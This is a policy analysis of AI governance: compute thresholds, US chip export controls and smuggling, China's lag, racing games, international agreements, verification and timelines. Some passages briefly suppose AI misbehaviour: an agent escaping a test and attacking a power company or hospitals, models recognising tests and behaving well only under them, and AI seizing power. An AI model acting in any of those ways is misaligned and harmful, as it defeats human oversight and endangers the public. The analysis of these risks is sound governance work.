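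Experts were divided about compute thresholds in a 2025 survey. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. Some liked that outsiders can measure and verify training compute. Others objected that compute thresholds go out of date quickly and that companies can game them, for example by stopping a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶. But the experts widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

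The survey began in mid-September 2024, days after OpenAI released its first model designed to reason at length, and ended in mid-October, so the answers probably understate concern about compute used after training. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, they also didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem more desirable than they are.

The experts' view is compatible with using a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models need testing, then using the tests to judge whether those models are dangerous. Testing a harmless model wastes some of the developer's money, while missing a dangerous one could be much worse. But a missed model is unlikely to be the first of its kind, because new abilities have mostly appeared first in models trained with a great deal of compute and only later in cheaper ones. A threshold that catches the first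 such model gives governments some warning before the cheaper ones arrive.

This argument doesn't work for specialised models. One of the main limits Sastry and colleagues list is that some models need little compute but have dangerous capabilities. A model trained only on biological data might help someone design a virus even if its training used far less compute than a threshold meant for chatbots, so rules for such models would need a different trigger.

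As developers use more computing power after training, compute thresholds become less informative but access to chips becomes more important. A developer that runs 100,000 copies of a model to do research needs a huge number of chips, even if training the model took few.

### Four years of export controls

US export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of withholding chips. The US has changed the rules often, sometimes loosening them.

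| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department requires licences to sell the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips with different tiers of countries |
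| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Until November 2026, the main gap in the controls was that they covered chips shipped to China better than chips Chinese companies rented outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026).

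Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the cutoff for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the cutoff is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

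At the useful speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That is plenty for ordinary business, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need the permitted number of chips at nearly 40 data centres. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so a customer can't get round the limit just by using many small ones. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence.

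Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying US company. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to see the full effect.

Like the June order on frontier models, the November rule followed an alarming event, in this case a scandal over Nvidia chips that may have reached China. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, even though export controls are the Commerce Department's job. This is more evidence that at least a few senior officials can change chip policy very easily. It also means that another administration could loosen the rule again just as easily.

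### The gap in computing power

The controls seem to have kept China well behind in hardware. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, owns a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

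Their method is also a good test of whether outsiders can detect large amounts of compute. They estimated the buildings' power capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite images and estimating how much heat these could remove. They left out a group of buildings with too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Water vapour over a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that other buildings were in use. Then they used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

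The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The images show roughly how much computing a site can do, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

The gap extends beyond one site. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If each has the computing power of 0.76 H100s, as Cottier and Bye estimate, all of them together would have about three fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

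But companies that are far behind in compute may still be able to build a frontier model. If the chips at Horinger ran as efficiently as those in the earlier example, 81,000 H100s could do 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times California's threshold. The compute gap limits how many such models Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run first and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

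China is also trying to become less dependent on American hardware. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If each performed only as well as a 910C, the site would have about a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. This is a long-term drawback of the controls, because withholding chips has no effect on customers who no longer want them.

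### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of what Chinese data centres contain can miss two large sources of compute, one of which is smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 13 times the capacity of Horinger.

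Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. Only China's figures would count a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia as trade between the two. Many of the servers may also be ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those linked to Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The researchers estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

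This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but weaker evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which depends partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Even a third of that would be more than four times the capacity of Horinger.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia maintains that it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But after an 11-hour interview, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted that some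 Nvidia chips had gone there.

That admission doesn't prove the case against Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) notes that public records don't establish that anyone illegally diverted the chips. Hashim and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, so more will probably come out.

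The case is still a useful test of the argument that chips are easy to count. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks Nvidia had made on the company. Chips are countable in principle, but that helps only if someone is required to keep the count and someone else checks it. A registry that tracked each chip from the factory would have quickly shown the committee how many Megaspeed had bought.

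Renting chips abroad was a simpler way round the controls. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, complained that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. Before the November rule, that figure was on course to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

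The supply already appeared to be tightening. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set its overseas partners a 51% non-Chinese quota, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The rising price suggests that smugglers can't meet demand, though demand is also growing quickly elsewhere.

The reaction to the scandal also shows that, because the supply chain is concentrated, a few companies could cut off much of the trade within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks paused loans for data centres there. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

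### Why Chinese models are still close behind

Estimates put Chinese developers less than a year behind American ones, even though they have much less compute. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one. Open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed models by a similar amount. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they are about 4.4 months behind in how long a task they can complete. The gap in hacking ability is wider, at 6–7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

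The shortest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first matched that model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights on 4 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case all these lags are too short.

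Estimates of China's lag range from two to nine months, which is surprisingly short. By a rough calculation, if the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a country with a seventh of the compute should be about 17 months behind. The lag may be shorter partly because a Chinese company can put a larger share of its chips into a single training run, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. Efficient algorithms also help, as DeepSeek V3 showed, and so do smuggled and rented chips, which the seven-to-one ratio may not fully include.

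Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain some of the rest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three things that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the output of American models. A company that distills a competitor's model benefits from the competitor's compute without owning it. This would also explain why Chinese models can stay just behind the frontier but rarely pass it. Chip controls can't prevent distillation, though American companies can try to block the accounts used for it.

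Chinese companies might have been level or ahead without the controls, so the short lag doesn't show that the controls failed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and China had been building its own chip industry since well before 2022. Enforcement was also weak for most of the period, so the record is better evidence about poorly enforced controls than about strict ones.

The next year should be more informative. If the November rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented compute, and the lag should grow during 2027. But according to Parekh, the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, renting and distillation in the same month. It will therefore be hard to tell which of the three measures caused any increase in the lag.

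### Does slowing a rival lower the risk?

A longer lead could reduce the risk of catastrophe by letting the leading developers slow down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down for a while and still catch up later, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers in parallel.

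Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. If five American companies split US compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese national project. If smuggling and renting doubled China's supply, the Chinese project would have slightly more than each American company. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on enforcing the chip controls, and perhaps on American companies being willing to cooperate.

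It also depends on what the leader does with the time. Suppose American developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they hurry and a 6% chance if they spend six more months on safety, while Chinese developers have a 5% chance. The total risk is about 15% if the Americans hurry. Controls that lengthen the lead reduce it to about 11% if the Americans use the extra time for safety, but leave it at 15% if they don't. If the Americans don't use the time and Chinese developers respond to falling behind by skipping safety tests, raising their own risk to 7%, the total rises to about 16%. The controls might instead lower the Chinese risk by delaying the most dangerous models until safety methods are better.

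American officials mostly present the controls as a way to win the AI race. Senator Scott told the hearing that "losing this race is not an option", and BIS describes the November rule as protecting national security. In May, Trump said he dropped his draft order on frontier models partly to stay ahead of China. People who want to win a race usually try to keep a longer lead rather than use it to slow down. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government limit how fast American companies advance, so that the lead could be used for safety work.

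The controls could also push Chinese developers in directions that American policy affects less. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that industry constraints and government policy have led these developers to compete on other kinds of progress. A Chinese company that needs no American chips or models would have less to lose by ignoring American concerns about safety.

The benefit is clearer for open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on American developers slowing down. Once a company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, criminals anywhere can run it and remove its safeguards. If chip controls delay such a model by six months, software companies have six more months to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. But American companies publish weights too. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by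 Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stopping every Chinese release would give defenders only about three more months, unless American companies also stopped publishing their weights.

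## Can rules hold across borders?

International rules on dangerous technology have held best when cheating was easy to notice or brought little gain. As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI model may be or how much compute a developer may use. The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, and other governments have signed declarations that carry no penalties. Checking a limit on very large training runs looks feasible, because they need huge data centres, but nobody has set up the inspections this would require.

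### Why each side speeds up

Suppose the United States and China each choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast. A country gains 3 points if it gets ahead and loses 3 if it falls behind. Going fast also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries. Assume this risk lowers each country's score by 1 point if one goes fast and by 1.5 if both do, because one reckless country may be enough to cause a disaster and a second adds less risk. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

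| | China is careful | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **US goes fast** | 2, −4 | −1.5, −1.5 |

The United States and China each do better by going fast, whatever the other does. Going fast gets a country 2 instead of 0 if the other is careful, and −1.5 instead of −4 if the other also goes fast. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both go fast and get −1.5, although both would have got 0 by being careful.

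Companies face the same problem, and a government can solve it among its own companies with a law that binds them all, but no government can bind other countries this way. A strict national rule may also push development elsewhere, because a company can train its next model abroad or lose customers to a foreign competitor. This risk is smaller if the rule covers every company that sells in the country, wherever it develops its models, as the EU's rules do. It is also smaller for a country with a long lead in AI.

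If governments thought the catastrophe was four times as bad, each country would lose 4 points when one goes fast and 6 when both do.

| | China is careful | China goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **US goes fast** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

The United States now prefers to be careful if China is careful, but still prefers to go fast if China does. With these numbers, it should be careful if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to be careful too. If the fear doubled again, each country would do better by being careful whatever the other did, and neither would need a treaty.

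So whether a treaty needs penalties depends on what governments fear. If they mostly fear coming second, it has to punish cheating. A country gains 2 points by cheating on a careful rival, so if inspectors catch 60% of cheating, the penalty has to exceed 3.3 points. If governments mostly fear losing control of AI, inspections might be enough without any penalty, because each side only needs to know that the other is being careful. American officials who defend chip controls as a way to win the race talk as though they mostly fear coming second. A frightening accident could shift their concern towards losing control.

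### What governments had agreed by December 2026

| Date (2026) | Agreement or statement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July | 29 countries found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai | Signed agreement |
| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for control of frontier models | Written appeal |
| 25–26 September | The US and China announce a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate written statements |
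| 9 November | The Paris Call on AI safety and security | Signed declaration, no penalties |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Mostly spoken accounts |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | Request to UN members |

The American and Chinese statements of September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Neither statement limits what anyone may build, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the alert channel and also planned to exchange good practice in testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert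 Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

The channel could still prevent a catastrophe. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick and believable explanation could stop the two countries from retaliating, even if they kept racing.

The Shenzhen talks produced less in writing. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…*, Voice of America (2026) found no written statement from the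 talks that included this. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or just switching the system on. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

The Paris Call has a much longer text but lacks the most important signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, no longer including Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026),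 in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting.

The developers made one fairly specific promise, to have ways of shutting down models under their control "including during training and internal use". This is useful because many AI laws are weak on internal use. The developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in the United States, which has no binding federal standard for frontier models. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it as weak.

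Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version of the text, lists verification among the things that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. A text that governments can revise and join within a day is highly changeable, largely because it requires so little of them.

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But a Secretary-General can't make states negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December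 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the deadline.

The September appeal comes closest to proposing an enforcement body. Its signers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Neither the United States nor China is among the signers listed in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

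### What it would take to check a limit

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verifying a limit on training compute would take several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps that the others must fill.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What exists now |
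|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres | Where each country says its chips are | No international register |
| Satellite images and power use | Large sites missing from the declarations | Research groups already measure data centres this way |
| Chip counts | Chips missing from the declared sites | Makers' sales records, but no full registry |
| Inspections | What the chips are doing | No inspections between states |
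| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | Legal protection in some places, such as California |

How hard it is to catch a cheat depends mostly on how low the limit on training compute is. At the useful speed of the chips in the last section's examples, a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over a year would take about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts. That is close to the size of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI measured from satellite images. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about one megawatt and 790 chips, which could fit in a warehouse.

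Smuggling makes the initial count of chips difficult. SemiAnalysis thinks 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If the count missed a tenth of that capacity, the uncounted chips would draw 150 megawatts, more than enough for a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

Inspectors at a declared site would also have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. Under one proposal, the company would keep sealed records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some at random and repeat the recorded steps on a computer both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 would catch at least one false record 95% of the time. The method would work only for chips inspectors know about, and engineers have yet to show that it works across a whole frontier data centre.

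A treaty meant to slow AI progress would also have to cover chips that run AI systems doing research. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether chips are being used for research or ordinary customer service than to spot a huge training run.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and bans any above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that limit, so the agreement would ban new models on the scale of those already in wide use.

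Members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone cheating would have to gather many more chips than the treaty lets them keep outside those facilities. Members would use chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers to check on one another, and could act against a country that refused to stop.

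Better algorithms are a serious problem for this design. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, then in four years a training run at the limit could achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The proposal therefore also bans research that would make superintelligence easier to build. But a few people with laptops can do some of that research, and a government would have to watch scientists closely to stop it. Many people who would accept data centre inspections would reject that surveillance.

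The biggest objection is that the governments concerned don't want such a treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The treaty would also make cheating more valuable, since a country that secretly continued after others stopped could gain a decisive lead. Governments that mostly fear coming second would be very unlikely to risk being overtaken this way. Those that think superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control would have much less reason to cheat.

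### What older treaties achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and countries have cut production and use of the controlled chemicals by about 99%. A few large companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries an economic reason to join. Rich countries have also paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch.

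Countries report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The treaty worked, but scientists took about six years to expose the cheating, which would be far too long for AI.

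The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent for an AI treaty, because nuclear weapons give a country power over its rivals. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Five had tested them when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them now. The treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low, because some countries never wanted the bomb and others relied on American protection.

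The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much goes missing. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Catching a country that cheats doesn't always stop it. North Korea was caught cheating, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

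The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has almost as many members as the nuclear treaty but no inspectors, and its support office has about four staff. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Most members probably do comply, but this may be because biological weapons are hard to aim and of little use to most armies.

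| | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear treaty | Biological convention | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a few suppliers control something essential? | Yes | Largely | No | Yes for chips, no for published models |
| Can outsiders see cheating? | Yes, in the air | Often, with inspectors | Rarely | Large data centres, but not what they run |
| How much does a cheat gain? | Little | A great deal | Usually little | Possibly a great deal |
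| Is there a good substitute? | Yes | Partly, such as an ally's protection | Yes, other weapons | Partly, such as weaker AI |

Before and during training, AI resembles nuclear weapons, because developers need scarce equipment and large buildings. A finished model is more like a germ, because people can copy it and hide it in a small space. Agreements are therefore more likely to work if they apply before training is complete. But chips are much harder to control than plutonium, because companies buy millions of them for ordinary business and newer ones do more work with less power. An AI treaty with no inspections would probably do about as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, except that countries would have a stronger reason to cheat.

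### Who could do the checking

Most countries could not yet do much of this work themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, rates how ready 24 countries were on 31 August 2026. Fewer than 40% of them, or nine at most, had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits.

| What countries had fairly stable arrangements for | Share of the 24 |
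|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Warning other countries of risks and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controls on how AI systems are deployed | About a fifth |

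So countries are better at attending meetings and writing standards than at testing models or warning one another. The shares are probably lower worldwide, because 13 of the 24 countries are rich and the World Internet Conference finds that rich countries are better prepared. But its ratings rely on public information, so they may miss what intelligence agencies can do. Most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions, and Chinese AI companies contributed, but the weaknesses the conference finds are common to many countries and don't obviously favour China.

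Only a few countries build frontier models, so not every country needs its own testers. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an AI agency could provide inspectors in the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies from several countries, has already run joint tests of AI agents. It could train the first inspectors, though it has no power to enter data centres.

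A shared agency could do less about the lack of incident reporting. If an AI agent breaks into hospitals in ten countries, each country has to notice the attack, work out that it is connected to the others and warn the other countries within hours. In Barbados, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. Governments could start sharing this information now, without first agreeing on how powerful AI should be allowed to become.

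## Could governance come too late, miss the danger or make things worse?

AI governance could fail in each of these ways, but none of them is a good reason to give up on it. New laws may well take effect after the most dangerous AI arrives, although officials with emergency powers can act within days. Rules that make companies use safety methods do little if nobody has invented good ones, but limits on development can help even then. Good evidence from other industries shows that regulation can also give power to large companies or to the state. There is much less evidence on what happens when a pause ends.

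### Laws that start in 2028 or later

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, which would be very quick for a bill that is still a draft, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest of the three bills, but they call this delay its biggest problem.

The delay looks worst to people who expect AI to take over AI research soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI as having taken over once a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", and they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

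Their main evidence comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a set of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. On those figures, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

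That number is very uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate of 1.9 became anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, AI would have sped up progress by only about 8%. For the public version, METR also cut its evidence that growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration, so outsiders can't check that step.

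The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a survey in April and May.

| Forecasters | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
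| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Beat nine in ten professionals in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 |

The panel's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The overall chance that it arrives by 2039 is therefore about 20%. The two groups used different milestones, but they still disagree, because AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would meet the panel's definition if it were cheap enough.

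Neither group has a perfect record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their forecast dates also move a lot. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

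The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The panel also answered six months before METR's study came out. The truth may well lie between the two groups, but planning on having until 2050 would be reckless.

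A law that may come too late can still be worth passing. Suppose a law would halve the risk if it took effect before dangerous AI arrived, and would otherwise do nothing. It would cut the risk by 20% on average if there were a 60% chance that the AI came first, and by 45% if that chance were 10%. Campaigners should therefore care about the start date nearly as much as about the contents.

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes them as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The export controls of June 2026 showed that officials can force a model offline within days even without such a law. But the Secretary could act only after someone noticed the danger, and the government evaluators that SAFE would place inside companies would probably not start for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary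 would depend on voluntary tests, companies' own reports and whistleblowers, especially for models that companies never release. Sending the evaluators in earlier might improve the bill more than adding any new power.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months and has called for a pause. If he is right, none of the bills in Congress will matter. Only presidents, regulators with existing powers and the companies themselves could act in time.

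### Rules for safety that nobody knows how to build

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a highly capable AI system will keep doing what its developers intend, so regulators can't require this in the way a building code requires a bridge to carry a certain load, which engineers know how to achieve. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to be working as researchers in 2027, and they think companies are not on track to solve this problem for those systems.

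The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits in a proposed federal framework all rely on methods that do not exist yet. If a law required them now, companies would have to improvise their own methods.

An AI law could make developers show that a model is safe without telling them how, much as US drug law does with effectiveness. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a drug works before selling it. The legislators didn't know which drugs worked or how to make better ones, but companies had to run controlled trials to produce the evidence.

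A drug company can give a pill to half the patients in a trial and count who recovers, but a developer can't safely find out whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance. The model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. Until someone invents a better test, strictly requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. People who think the next few models could be catastrophic may want a ban, but they should say so, because a ban needs far more political support than a testing law.

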